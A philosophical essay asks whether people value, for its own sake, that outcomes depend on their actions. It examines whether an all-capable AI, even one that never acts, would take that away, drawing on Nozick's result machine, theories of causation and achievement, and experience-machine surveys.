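# Whether human value includes having one's own actions matter, and what an AI that could do everything would do to it

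## The argument and the ideas it uses

People care how things turn out, and many also want to help bring about the outcome themselves. A parent, for example, may want her son to learn to read and also want to be the one who teaches him. The two wishes usually go together because someone who wants a good outcome has to work for it. If an artificial intelligence (AI) could bring about any outcome people want, better and faster than they could, they would no longer have to work for it. Nobody has built such an *all-capable AI*. The question is whether people would lose something while the AI gave them everything else, and whether they would lose it even if the AI did nothing.

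The argument that it would has four steps.

1. People value, for its own sake, that outcomes depend on what they do.
2. An action matters in this way only if it is needed.
3. Where an all-capable AI exists, no human action is needed, even if the AI never acts.
4. So building the AI destroys part of what its builders meant it to serve.

The argument applies even if the AI is not hostile and its builders are careful. It applies most strongly to an AI whose makers want it to honour everything that people value. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, where those wishes agree. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts with a procedure called the initial dynamic, which works out what humanity would want. The procedure may replace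 itself with something else, or shut down, if humanity would want that.

### The terms, and the case of Mara

Suppose Mara works on a disease that kills 1,000 people a year. She will have a cure in 10 years. Without her, other people would have one in 15. An AI could supply one in a day. In the example, these numbers are certain, so luck plays no part.

A thing has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, as saving the patients is, and *instrumental value* if it is valuable for what it brings about, as Mara's microscope is. Step 1 treats Mara's own part in the cure as having final value. On this view, she wants the cure and also wants it to depend on her, and she would still want it to depend on her if she discovered that her part brought no further benefit to anyone. This goes beyond most of the familiar reasons for wanting to be useful, which are instrumental. Work brings wages,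 respect and company, and people whose skills others rely on have some say in how they are treated. If an AI gave Mara all of these in some other way, she would still be missing something, according to step 1.

Step 1 is also a claim about what people value, so it could be false of many of them. A different claim is that people's lives go better when things depend on them, whether or not they care about that. The argument doesn't need this second claim as long as the AI's job is to serve what people value. But anyone who wants to call the result a loss, and not just a disappointment, will probably want to make both claims.

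*Efficacy* is the power of one's own actions to bring about outcomes one cares about. A particular action meets the test of *difference-making* if the outcome would have been absent, later or worse without it. The disease would eventually be cured without Mara, so her work makes a difference only by bringing the cure sooner. Step 2 therefore has to be about difference-making. If "needed" meant that the cure could never have come otherwise, her work would not matter even in a world without AI, nor would most people's, and the AI would have nothing to take away.

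Whether the same work by Mara makes a difference depends on the *baseline*, the situation we compare it with. If she stays at home and her colleagues carry on, the cure comes five years later than it would have with her. If she stays at home and the AI does the work instead, the cure comes almost at once, and the patients lose nothing by her absence.

An *achievement* is a result that someone reaches through her own competent and difficult effort, whether or not anyone needed it. Mara's cure would be an achievement even if an AI had found the same molecule the day before and left it in a drawer. Step 1 must therefore be about dependence rather than achievement, since people could still achieve things if an AI could do everything.

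### An AI that acts, one that stands by, one that never acts

In the first case, the AI acts, so the cure arrives tomorrow and Mara's ten years of research lose their purpose. Step 3 is well supported here, at least for this disease, because nothing she does will make the cure come sooner.

A *backstop AI* acts only if people fail or ask it to. With such an AI, Mara does the research and finds the cure in year 10 without its help. How much difference she makes depends on what the AI's designers count as failure. If it steps in as soon as she resigns, her resignation doesn't harm the patients. If it waits until every laboratory has given up, her five-year lead matters as much as it would without the AI. Letting people ask for help is also a problem, because people are dying of the disease in the meantime and somebody is likely to ask.

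An *unused AI* never acts, whatever happens. If Mara resigns, the cure comes in year 15, just as it would have if nobody had built the AI. By the test of difference-making, she therefore matters as much as before, which contradicts step 3. To keep step 3, a defender has to change the meaning of "needed" from "the cure would not have come so soon without her" to "nothing else could have brought the cure so soon". The two readings agree about an AI that acts, but if the AI is unused, Mara is needed only on the first. A defender who adopts the second has to explain why anybody should care about what could have happened when it was never going to.

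### Where the worry came from

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, traces the general complaint to Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot" in its present sense. A factory manager in the play promises that his machines will end poverty and free everyone from degrading labour. His engineer, Alquist, answers that there was "some kind of virtue in toil and weariness". Alquist is talking about robots that do the work, which is the easiest case for the argument.

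Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", published in *Astounding Science Fiction* in July 1947, goes further, at least in its wording. Underhill sells clumsy household androids in a small town. Sleek black machines called humanoids arrive from another planet under a Prime Directive "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", and one of them asks him to sign over his business. "Human enterprise is no longer necessary, now that we have come," it tells him. When he says that he would rather take care of himself, it replies that people no longer have to, "because we exist". Taken literally, that is very nearly step 3, because the humanoid ties the end of human usefulness to the machines' existence. Before any humanoid enters his house, Underhill does the tiny job of mending a sagging screen on the kitchen door and ends up whistling, plainly pleased to have done it.

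The plot, though, is about machines that act relentlessly. They take over the trucking company, help the police, and plan to have a humanoid drive every car because driving is too dangerous for people. Readers have therefore taken it as a story about liberty. Monsen (2007), reviewing Williamson's work, describes robots so attentive to human safety that they stifled freedom and suppressed joy. Yudkowsky also cites the story as an example of how an AI could go wrong, objecting that its robots prevent pain without regard for liberty. Losing liberty is a different misfortune from losing efficacy. Mara could be free to do whatever she liked and still find that no cure depended on her.

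Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953) comes nearer to that second misfortune. Aliens called the Overlords bring peace and plenty to Earth, and human science withers. Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013) quotes a passage in which research "seemed futile" because the Overlords had probably found the answers ages before. An essay on the book, *Childhood’s End* (2016), quotes more of the passage, which says that people still had curiosity and the leisure to indulge it, so science did not decline for lack of time. Clarke's idea resembles step 3 but is limited to discovery. It does not apply easily to Mara, because a cure that stays in an Overlord's archive does not help her patients.

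The worry had appeared in the literature on AI design by 2004. Yudkowsky lists self-reliance among the things he wants an AI to protect. He also prints a question from Samantha Atkins, whose objection concerns an AI that intervenes. She feared that even a benevolent AI would be an alien "gift" and asked why humanity should not improve itself instead.

Yudkowsky took up the theme again in *Amputation of Destiny*, an essay in the series on "fun theory" that he indexed in January 2009. It criticizes the Culture, the society of Iain Banks's science-fiction novels, where superintelligences called Minds provide for everyone. Yudkowsky argues that "the humans need to be needed" and the Minds do not need them. He adds that roles which "any Mind could do better in a flash" will not give the humans the meaning they lack. The humans do perform these roles, but he holds that the Minds' ability to do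 them better is enough to spoil them. However, the Minds also run the Culture, and he objects partly because they have become the main characters of the story, which concerns the humans' standing as much as their usefulness.

In a comment under the essay, a reader whom Yudkowsky calls Zubon makes the distinction between ability and action explicit, describing a computer that "can but will not make all human efforts superfluous". Zubon worries that the computer might raise a human being to its own level, and that this person might not hold back. Yudkowsky suggests in reply that an AI could fence off people who grow too fast or slow down their experience of time. Neither of them asks whether the computer is already a problem even if it holds back.

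### Who disputes which step

Lederman partly agrees with step 1. He holds that service, meaning work that meets other people's significant needs, is good in itself and makes the life of the person doing it go better. He does not say the same of being the first to discover something, though he says he grew up believing it. He also reports a much stronger view from Karl Marx's 1844 notebooks, that people fully realise their nature only by producing what others need.

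Readers of *Amputation of Destiny* were less persuaded. One pointed out that when a tap breaks, we call a plumber and don't worry about our lost self-reliance. Another, whom Yudkowsky addresses as Robin, complained that the essay mostly stated its author's intuitions, which probably differ from those of most people. The complaint is fair, and it applies to the critics' intuitions too. The plumber example shows only that people do not want everything to depend on them. They can still want a few things to depend on them, such as their children or their life's work.

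Step 2 conflicts with the view of Bernard Suits, a Canadian philosopher who argued in the 1970s that games, or "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles", could give people purpose after machines had met their needs. Lederman agrees with Suits. He observes that chess has never been more popular, decades after a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and that he knows of nobody who gave up the high jump because of aeroplanes. A defender of step 2 can answer that these are achievements and that the step concerns something else. The dispute is then whether achievement is a good enough substitute. Jason Polak, commenting on the essay, thought it hopeless to expect most people to find meaning in pursuits that are no more than games.

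Lederman's discussion of discovery also contains what amounts to a counterexample to step 3. Suppose we learned that an alien had found penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming. Lederman thinks nobody would judge Fleming's life the worse for it, because Fleming relieved the suffering and the alien did not. The alien is like an unused AI, since it had the cure and did nothing for us with it. The cases differ in that Fleming knew nothing of the alien, while Mara knows about the AI. But if her knowledge makes the difference, then the AI's existence alone does not cause the harm, and step 3 needs rewriting. A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* supplies a case in which the person does know. In one of Banks's novels, a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, and it argues that this takes nothing from him, just as a helicopter takes nothing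 from a climber who walks up.

Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google's AlphaGo in 2016 and later retired, felt otherwise. Lederman quotes him as saying that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". This is testimony that a machine's ability can spoil a human pursuit for someone, and more such testimony would strengthen step 3. But Lee had lost the top rank, and rank depends on comparison with others in a way that curing a disease does not.

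Lederman accepts something close to step 4. He says everyone should agree that humanity would lose something of value if machines met every important need and so ended needed work. He denies that this loss would outweigh the gains, since love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it. He quotes John Danaher, an Irish lawyer and philosopher, who writes more bluntly that "Work is bad for most people most of the time." Step 4 is compatible with all of this, because it claims only that people would lose part of what they value. Lederman is harshest on those who claim more, and calls it a strange narcissism to lament the end of other people's suffering and disease because it takes away your chance to be a hero.

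## What it takes for an action to matter

According to step 2, an action matters only if it is needed. Whether that is true depends on what "matters" means, and people use the word for at least five things. Take someone who acts, and an outcome she cares about:

- She *causes* the outcome if a chain of events runs from her action to it, just as it would have run if nobody else had been in a position to bring it about.
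- She *makes a difference* to it if it would have been absent, later or worse without her action.
- She is *needed* for it if nothing else could have brought it about as soon and as well.
- She *achieves* it if it is difficult for her to reach and she reaches it through her own competence.
- She *decides for herself* if she picks the aim from among several that she could have pursued, and nobody picks it for her.

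Making a difference depends on what would have happened without Mara, and being needed depends on what could have happened without her. In a world without AI, Mara has all five. She chose which disease to work on, her research is hard and she is good at it, and her work produces the cure. Without her, the cure would have come five years later, and we can suppose that no other laboratory could have matched her pace. The five often occur together in ordinary life, so people rarely have to say which one they care about.

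### Causing without making a difference

The philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1973 that we think of a cause as "something that makes a difference". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes this remark as the guiding idea of a family of theories. Strevens (2007), in *Mackie Remixed*, spells out the simplest of them, in which an action made a difference to an event if and only if the event would not have happened without it. If that theory were right, causing an event would be the same as making a difference to it.

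The standard counterexample comes from Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy throws first, and her rock breaks it. Billy's aim is just as good, and a moment later his rock flies through the empty space where the bottle stood. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because Suzy's rock reached the bottle before Billy's could. Suzy broke the bottle, but by the simple test she made no difference, since it would have broken anyway. The definition in the list above also counts whether the outcome would have come later without her, but by that definition the only difference she made was that the bottle broke a moment sooner.

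A defender of the simple theory can reply that a breakage at noon and a breakage a second later are different events, so the one that happened did depend on Suzy. Lewis rejected this reply. A man might eat dinner and then drink poison, which works more slowly on a full stomach. If a slightly later death is a different death, his dinner caused his death, which it plainly didn't. Something can also make a difference, at least to timing, without being a cause. In Jonathan Bennett's example, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. People living nearby would have welcomed the delay, but it would be odd to say that the rain caused the fire.

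Lewis tried instead to define causation by the process that actually took place. If Billy were absent and everything else stayed the same, Suzy's rock would follow the same path and break the bottle in the same way, and the breakage would then depend on her throw. The process itself is alike with or without Billy, so Lewis counted her as the cause in both cases. The definition of causing in the list follows this idea, but it fails in some cases. If a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, the soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank. The sergeant's shout reaches them exactly as it would have if he had shouted alone, so the definition wrongly counts him as a cause too. Lewis later developed a different theory, partly because of this case, but the older idea is good enough for rocks and cures.

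Sometimes the backup never acts. Two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires, and the other sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire. She killed the dictator, even though the second assassin would have killed him if she hadn't. A backstop AI that would step in as soon as Mara gave up is like the second assassin.

### The other nine pairs

The five senses form ten pairs, and Suzy's case separates only one of them. The pair that bears most on an unused AI is making a difference and being needed. Suppose a man on a crowded bus gives up his seat to a woman on crutches. He isn't needed, because thirty other passengers could have done the same, but he makes a difference, because they are all looking at their phones and none of them would have. Causing and being needed are even easier to separate. When one of six friends lights the candles on a birthday cake, that friend causes them to be lit,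 though any of the other five could have done it.

Causing something isn't an achievement when the task is easy, as when someone switches on a lamp. A person can also achieve something without making a difference. A woman who bakes her first good loaf after months of bad ones has achieved something, even if her husband would otherwise have bought one just as good that day and the family would have had as much bread. And a person can be needed without achieving anything, as when a school won't take a boy on a trip without a signature that only his mother can give.

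Deciding for oneself is distinct from causing a result, making a difference to it, being needed, and achieving something difficult. A courier who delivers flowers that one stranger chose for another causes them to arrive but didn't decide to send them. A woman who thinks hard about whom to vote for decides for herself, but she makes no difference when her candidate wins by 20,000 votes. A girl whose parents tell her to interpret at a doctor's surgery is needed, because she is the only person there who speaks both her grandmother's language and the doctor's, but her parents made the choice. A boy whose parents made him learn the violin achieves something difficult when he passes the hardest examination. *The Elements of Well-Being*, an essay on what makes a life go well, lists autonomy and significant achievement as separate elements and argues that such elements don't have to be combined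 to benefit someone. On that account, the boy gains something from passing even though he never chose the violin.

Anyone who is needed also makes a difference, because if nothing else could have brought the outcome about as soon and as well, it would have been absent, later or worse without them. Making a difference to whether an event happens at all is normally enough for causing it. Hall reports in *2 concepts of causation* that every counterfactual analysis he knows of accepts this. So a capable helper stops you from being needed, then from making a difference, and then from being a cause. You are no longer needed if the helper could do the job, as with the unused AI. You no longer make a difference if the helper would have done it just as soon without you, as with the backstop AI. You stop being a cause only when the helper actually does it, as with the AI that acts.

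### Achievement and the value of difficulty

Achievement falls outside that order because it doesn't depend on what anyone else would or could have done. Gwen Bradford gives the most detailed account of it in her book *Achievement* (2015). In a 2016 post for *Featured Philosop-her*, she summarises an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product may be worth a great deal, like a cure for cancer, or nothing. Running a marathon in record time is a great achievement, even though nobody is better off because the runner crossed a line.

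Under the difficulty condition, reaching the top of Everest by helicopter isn't an achievement, and neither is tying your shoelaces unless, like Bradford's character Jim, you have only one arm. The competence condition rules out succeeding by accident. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017) illustrates it with a lottery winner, who has done something exceptionally hard to do, but only by luck. Bradford doesn't require that success be likely and allows that luck may play a large part, so she counts the development of penicillin as an achievement. Portmore (2007), in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice*, calls Fleming's discovery a windfall because it came from his failure to keep mould out of his cultures. They may both be right, since noticing a mould by accident and developing a drug are different tasks.

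Bradford's book treats difficulty as purely a matter of effort, as von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*. Chatting in your native language is complex but takes no effort, while holding a heavy rock over your head for a couple of minutes is simple but hard. Effort also varies from person to person, so if a third grader tries hard enough to swim a mile within an hour, that is as much of an achievement for her as an Olympic gold medal was for Michael Phelps. Von Kriegstein thinks this misses something, because Phelps has surely achieved more as a swimmer than any child has. But the relativity is important for the argument about AI, because a machine that can find a cure in a day doesn't make the research any less difficult for Mara.

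Bradford uses a form of *perfectionism* to explain why difficulty is good even though people so often avoid it. Perfectionism is the view that it is good for human beings to exercise their most characteristic capacities. Philosophers since Aristotle have counted reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Doing something difficult exercises the will, and doing it competently exercises reason. An achievement exercises both in a single process, and Bradford holds that this unity adds further value. Every achievement has the value of this process whatever it produces, though a valuable product makes it better still.

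Bradford raises the obvious objection to her own account. Washing all your clothes in a basin with a washboard would be very difficult, so on her account it would be a valuable achievement, but surely nobody with a washing machine has any reason to do it. She replies first that people often do things of this kind, such as baking bread and brewing beer when they could easily get better bread and beer. Since they do it in their leisure time, they must think it worth doing for itself. Her second reply is that using the washboard seems pointless mainly because there are more valuable achievements to spend the day on.

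The second reply explains why you shouldn't give up your career to wash clothes on a washboard, but not why doing so would improve an otherwise empty afternoon, and a critic will say that it wouldn't. The reply about hobbies is better, but home brewers choose their difficulty and mostly enjoy it, so they are poor evidence that difficulty benefits someone who resents it.

Difficulty may also be valuable because of where it places us relative to other people. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) interprets the value of difficulty in terms of competition, and has to answer the objection that people also seem to gain from purely personal struggles. On such a view, achievement might be less safe from AI than it is on Bradford's, depending on whether a machine counts as a competitor, as Lee Sedol evidently felt it did.

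### Games

The hobbyist who refuses the machine resembles a golfer, because both choose a less efficient way to reach a goal. In *The Grasshopper*, first published in 1978, Suits (2014) defines a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and his fuller definition has three parts. A game has a goal that we can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole in the ground. Its rules forbid the most efficient ways of reaching that goal, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. And the player accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand only because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he didn't choose the obstacle.

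The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits as saying that adding needless obstacles is "decidedly irrational" except in a game, where it is essential. This partly settles the dispute over the washboard. Someone who takes up hand-washing for the challenge has adopted a rule against machines and is playing a game, but if she would rather have used the machine, the difficulty is just a nuisance.

Games, as Suits defines them, are also the clearest counterexample to step 2 if "matters" means achieving. In every game the player could reach the goal more easily if the rules allowed it, and often somebody else could reach it for her. So a person can achieve something even when her action isn't needed to reach the goal. For example, a mountaineer would be no better off as a climber if there were no helicopters that could take her to the summit.

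In *Games and the Good*, Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about what makes games good. Hurka says their value comes from two goods, their difficulty and the player's love of difficulty for its own sake. Tasioulas says the main good in games is play. *Games and the Good Life* defends a view that allows for both. If Tasioulas is right, the value of games doesn't support step 2, because people can play without being needed.

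A defender of step 2 can point out, however, that a game works only because its goal matters so little. It doesn't matter to anyone whether the ball gets into the hole, so the golfer can accept a rule against carrying it there. Mara can't accept a similar rule against asking the AI, because if her research took ten years, 10,000 people would die of the disease in the meantime. She could still achieve something by working out the cure herself after the AI had supplied it to the patients, but she couldn't in good conscience let their lives depend on her achievement.

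### Whether the goal has to be worth reaching

That raises the question of how much the patients add to the achievement. Hurka begins with a model that ignores the worth of the goal. Suppose a main goal requires two intermediate goals, and each of those requires two smaller ones. Each goal that a person reaches, other than by luck, scores one point, plus one more for every goal she reached as a means to it. The four smallest goals score 1 each, the two intermediate ones 3 each and the main goal 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would total only 7. If someone reached the main goal without any complex means, it might score just 1. Complicated plans therefore score highly when they succeed, in chess as well as in medicine. Hurka differs here from Bradford, for whom complexity matters only because it usually demands effort. In a later lecture, Hurka (2024) separates significant achievements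 from trivial ones and adds that competence and success are worth more when the competence explains the success.

But Hurka also thinks that achieving a goal has further value when the goal is itself good. He compares political work that frees a nation from oppression with victory in an equally difficult chess tournament. He thinks freeing the nation is the better achievement, in itself as well as in its results. He borrows another example from Derek Parfit, about someone who spends his life working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives after his death, and its survival depends crucially on what he did, his life and activities were better than they would have been if the city had been lost.

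This matters a great deal for step 2. In a world where a button cures every disease, Hurka says, people could go through a doctor's procedures as a game, but they would miss "the distinctive good of producing intrinsic goods that would not otherwise exist". The last four words mean that this good requires making a difference. His example doesn't establish that requirement, because someone who plays at medicine while the button cures everyone neither causes a cure nor makes a difference to one, and we can't tell which lack explains the missing good. Mara with a backstop AI is a better test. Suppose she cures people, but the AI would have stepped in at once had she given up, so they would have recovered without her. She has the extra value if it comes from curing people, but not if it comes from producing goods that would not otherwise exist. The Venice example suggests the second reading,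 since the city's survival depends on the man's efforts, but Hurka never separates the two.

Simon Keller (2004) takes the opposite view about goals. He holds that achieving a goal, however crazy, makes a person better off in one respect, and that the benefit grows with the productive effort she puts in. He agrees that a person whose goal is to eat a bowlful of gravel is better off failing, but only because the gravel does her more harm than the success does good. As Portmore points out, T. M. Scanlon restricts the benefit to rational goals. Keller and Hurka don't contradict each other outright, because Keller is asking what is good for the person and Hurka is asking what is good. But on Keller's view, an AI that took over all the important work wouldn't affect this part of people's welfare as long as they still had goals to work towards.

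Portmore offers a third account, on which what matters is what a person has given up. Bert wants something badly, and has good reason to believe that he will get it only if he presses a button for an hour a day for a year. Carl is in the same position, but his button is stiffer and gives him twice as many minor aches. Neither task is difficult in the sense of needing skill or great stamina. Portmore thinks Carl nevertheless has more to gain from success, because it would redeem a larger sacrifice. On this account a windfall does not redeem a sacrifice, as when someone founds a company to get rich, goes bankrupt, and then inherits millions from an uncle. If an AI supplied the cure in the fifth year of Mara's research, she would be like that founder. She would have the result she had worked for, but it would not be her achievement. If the AI held back and she finished the work, her sacrifice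 would be redeemed, whether or not she had been needed.

### Where step 2 holds

The table shows what must be true of the world for an action to matter in each sense, and whether the action has to be needed.

| What "my action matters" means | What it requires of the world | Does step 2 hold? |
|---|---|---|
| I caused the outcome | A process that runs from my action to the outcome. Others may have been about to do the same. | No |
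| I made a difference | No backup that *would* have brought the outcome about as soon and as well. | Only if "needed" means that the outcome would have been absent, later or worse without me |
| I was needed | No backup that *could* have brought it about as soon and as well. | Yes, by definition |
| I achieved it | A goal that is difficult for me and that my competence can reach. | No |
| I decided for myself | Several aims open to me, and nobody who chooses between them for me. | No |

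Deciding for oneself depends least on being needed. Mara could choose which disease the AI should cure first and leave all the work to it, and the choice would still be her own. Harry Frankfurt describes cases in which someone stands ready to override a person's choice but never has to. These cases raise doubts about how open Mara's other options must be for the choice to be hers.

The argument therefore needs a narrower first step than it seemed to. People must want, for its own sake, either to make a difference or to be needed. Wanting to cause good things, achieve difficult ones or choose their own aims isn't enough, because those wishes can be satisfied even if nobody is needed. If people want to make a difference, an AI that acts can frustrate that wish, and so can a backstop AI that would have done the job just as soon, even if it never has to step in. An unused AI cannot, because it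 would have done nothing even if they had failed. It can frustrate only a wish to be needed, in the sense that nothing else could have done the job. That is a much stranger thing to want, since the man on the bus would have to mind that other passengers were able to do what he did.

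## Whether people value their own effect for its own sake

Step 1 is now the claim that people want, for its own sake, to make a difference or to be needed. Ordinary life gives us little evidence about this, because someone who makes a difference usually also gets the outcome she wanted and enjoys having brought it about. To find out whether she also values her own part, we would have to take that part away and leave her the outcome and the enjoyment. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, best known for his experience machine, imagined another machine that comes close to doing this.

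### Nozick's three machines

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick describes a famous thought experiment, the *experience machine*. He asks us to imagine floating in a tank with electrodes attached to our brains, while it seems to us that we are writing a great novel or making a friend. We choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while we are in the tank we don't know we are there. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs us to stay outside. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in, for three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just feel as though we were doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is not brave, kind or anything else. And we want contact with a reality deeper than one that people have made.

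Nozick's *transformation machine* turns you into whoever you would like to be, which satisfies the wish to be a certain sort of person. He is sure that nobody would use it and then happily plug into the experience machine, so he concludes that something else must matter too. He wonders whether it is making a difference in the world, and to test this he imagines the *result machine*, "which produces in the world any result you would produce". If you would have taken part in a joint project, the machine adds whatever you would have contributed.

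Suppose Mara owns a result machine. She goes sailing for ten years, and in year 10 the machine produces the cure she would have found, on the day she would have found it. Real patients recover. In the experience machine, she would only believe she had found a cure, and the patients would have to wait for someone else to find one.

We learn little about efficacy if Mara refuses the experience machine. She may refuse because she wants the patients to live, because she doesn't want to be wrong about her whole life, or because she would miss her friends. None of these reasons can explain why she would refuse the result machine, which doesn't change whether her patients live, whether she has her friends or whether her beliefs are true. It takes away only her part in the cure and whatever she would have felt while she worked.

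The result machine produces what Mara would have produced, so the cure still depends on her in a sense. If she had been a worse scientist, it would have come later or not at all. If she still minds, she must want the cure to depend on what she does, and not just on what she is like.

Unlike the result machine, an all-capable AI produces better results than people would have produced themselves. The patients are no worse off if Mara refuses the result machine, so her choice can show whether she values her own part, but not how much she would give up for it. She could refuse the machine and still be grateful for an AI that found the cure tomorrow.

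Nozick spends only a few lines on the result machine, and he never quite says that we would refuse it. What disturbs him most about all the machines is "their living of our lives for us". In *The Examined Life* (1989), he wrote that we want to alter reality and create something new in it ourselves, and want our choices to be real and free. He added that this connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. This claim about what makes lives go well is stronger than the argument about AI requires.

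The result machine also doesn't test exactly what step 1 now claims. While Mara is sailing, she doesn't cause the cure, her actions make no difference to it, and she achieves nothing as a scientist. If she minds, we can't tell which of these she minds. To test difference-making alone, we would have to compare two cases in which she finds the cure herself, with the result machine ready to produce it if she fails in only one of them. If she values making a difference for its own sake, she should prefer the case without the machine, other things being equal.

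That preference looks odd from the patients' side, since Mara would be wishing that they had no safeguard. A defender of step 1 can say that people have such preferences without being proud of them. A doctor who runs to a stranger's aid on a train, and treats him well, may feel a little deflated to learn that a better doctor in the next seat was about to get up. But her disappointment might be about rank or the thanks she had expected, rather than about whether she made a difference.

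### The hedonist's answer

*Hedonism* about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes. A hedonist can accept that Mara would refuse the result machine and explain her refusal by the pleasure of the work. Agheli (2020) gives this answer in *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate*. Nozick compares the pleasure Mara gets from a result in ordinary life with the pleasure she gets when the machine delivers it, but the comparison should also include her pleasure at having completed the work herself. That added pleasure can make ordinary life more pleasant even if the result alone pleases her no more than the machine's would, so Mara might refuse the machine simply because she would enjoy her life less with it.

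This is a fair objection to Nozick's version of the result machine, but we can revise the test to meet it. In the revised test, Mara also gets a pill that makes sailing as absorbing as research and, on the day the cure appears, makes her feel exactly as satisfied as if she had worked for it. She knows what the pill does, so nobody has deceived her. If she would still rather do the research, pleasure can't be the reason.

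Agheli would probably say that no pill could supply the right pleasure, because he thinks the pleasure of doing something is directed at a real action and can't exist without one. But Mara's two satisfactions feel the same and differ only in whether she did the work. A hedonist who counts one of them as better for her admits that something besides the feeling matters, which is what Nozick was trying to show.

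Kraut (2024) defends the importance of experience in another way. He sees no value in virtue that is never active and involves no conscious thoughts, feelings or desires, and he thinks the same objection applies to accomplishment. He says it would be better to count a *sense* of accomplishment among the things that make a life go well. His argument is a reason to think that an accomplishment does nothing for someone who never experiences it, but it doesn't show that the experience would do her as much good without the accomplishment. A meal does you no good unless you digest it, but that doesn't make digestion a substitute for the meal. Theunissen, replying to Kraut, starts from the same distinction between doing something and having the experience of doing it, and reads Nozick as relying on our reluctance to give up agency for a scripted show.

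Nozick gives a good reply to the hedonist in *The Examined Life*. He describes a man who is happy because he believes that critics admire his art and that his children love him, when they are all pretending. The man wants these things to be true, not just to feel pleased about them, and he is pleased because he thinks they are true. Mara's satisfaction probably works the same way. She would be pleased to have found the cure because she already wanted to find it, so the pleasure can't fully explain why she wanted to. This reply is stronger for people who set out to do something in particular than for those who drift into a task and come to like it, as many people do with their jobs.

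### What the surveys found

Nozick guessed how people would react to the experience machine, and philosophers have since tested his guess with surveys. The surveys don't cover the result machine, so they are only indirect evidence about whether people value efficacy. They are useful here mainly because they show how many other things can make people reject a machine.

Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave Nozick's own scenario to first-year students. Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the scenario in a 2010 paper. In his version, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man tells you that, because of a mix-up, you have spent your whole life plugged into an experience machine, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard told some undergraduates nothing about their real lives, others that they were really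 in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really multimillionaire artists.

Weijers then wrote a scenario that favours neither starting point. A stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He has to pick one for the rest of his life, and the students say which is best for him. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) reports a later pair of surveys that offered American adults a permanent place in a machine. Weijers told one of the two groups that all their family and friends had already accepted places in machines of their own.

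| Study | The choice | People asked | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers (2013) | Nozick's original scenario | 79 | 84% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Unplug, with no description of real life | 24 | 54% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Unplug, to a prison | 24 | 13% |
| De Brigard (2010) | Unplug, to riches in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Weijers (2013) | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 77 | 45% |
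| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 90% |
| Weijers (2018) | A machine for oneself | 140 | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 101 | 32% |

If people refuse Nozick's machine because they value reality, about as many should want to leave one when they learn they are already in it. Only about half of De Brigard's students did, even when told that a fortune awaited them in Monaco. He concluded that people prefer the life they already have, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) repeats the argument and adds that aversion to risk may also influence the choice. The finding seems stable, since an entry in FORRT's database of replications, *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Cova and colleagues in 2018, which succeeded.

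A successful repetition doesn't establish De Brigard's explanation, though. Each version had only 24 students, so a result of 50% is compatible with anything from about 30% to 70% in the population they came from, and we can't tell whether Monaco made any difference. The prison version is weak evidence about the effect of the status quo, because most people would avoid a prison wherever they started from. In another version, which was a better test, De Brigard stressed that life outside would be nothing like the life the students knew, and 59% chose to stay. According to Weijers, the philosopher Basil Smith later got a similar result, 71%, from a more varied group in two countries.

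Smith drew a different lesson from it. Someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, or thinks she knows, and minding that isn't a bias. The 2018 surveys support him. When participants were told that their family and friends had already gone into machines, the share who would go in rose from 42% to 68%. Many people who refuse the machine are apparently protecting their relationships. If so, efficacy explains less of the refusal, and the experience machine is weaker support for step 1.

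Weijers also measured how much the status quo contributed by itself. The share of people accepting the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in Boris's scenario than in Nozick's. Removing irrelevant details from the story accounted for 16 of those points, choosing for a stranger for 12, and removing the status quo for another 12. Status quo bias therefore appears in his data, but it accounts for less than a third of the difference.

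Other mistakes are common too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey ignored some part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Löhr's *The experience machine and the expertise defense* (2018) reports evidence that philosophers' training doesn't protect them from such errors. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46% imagined the case wrongly in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

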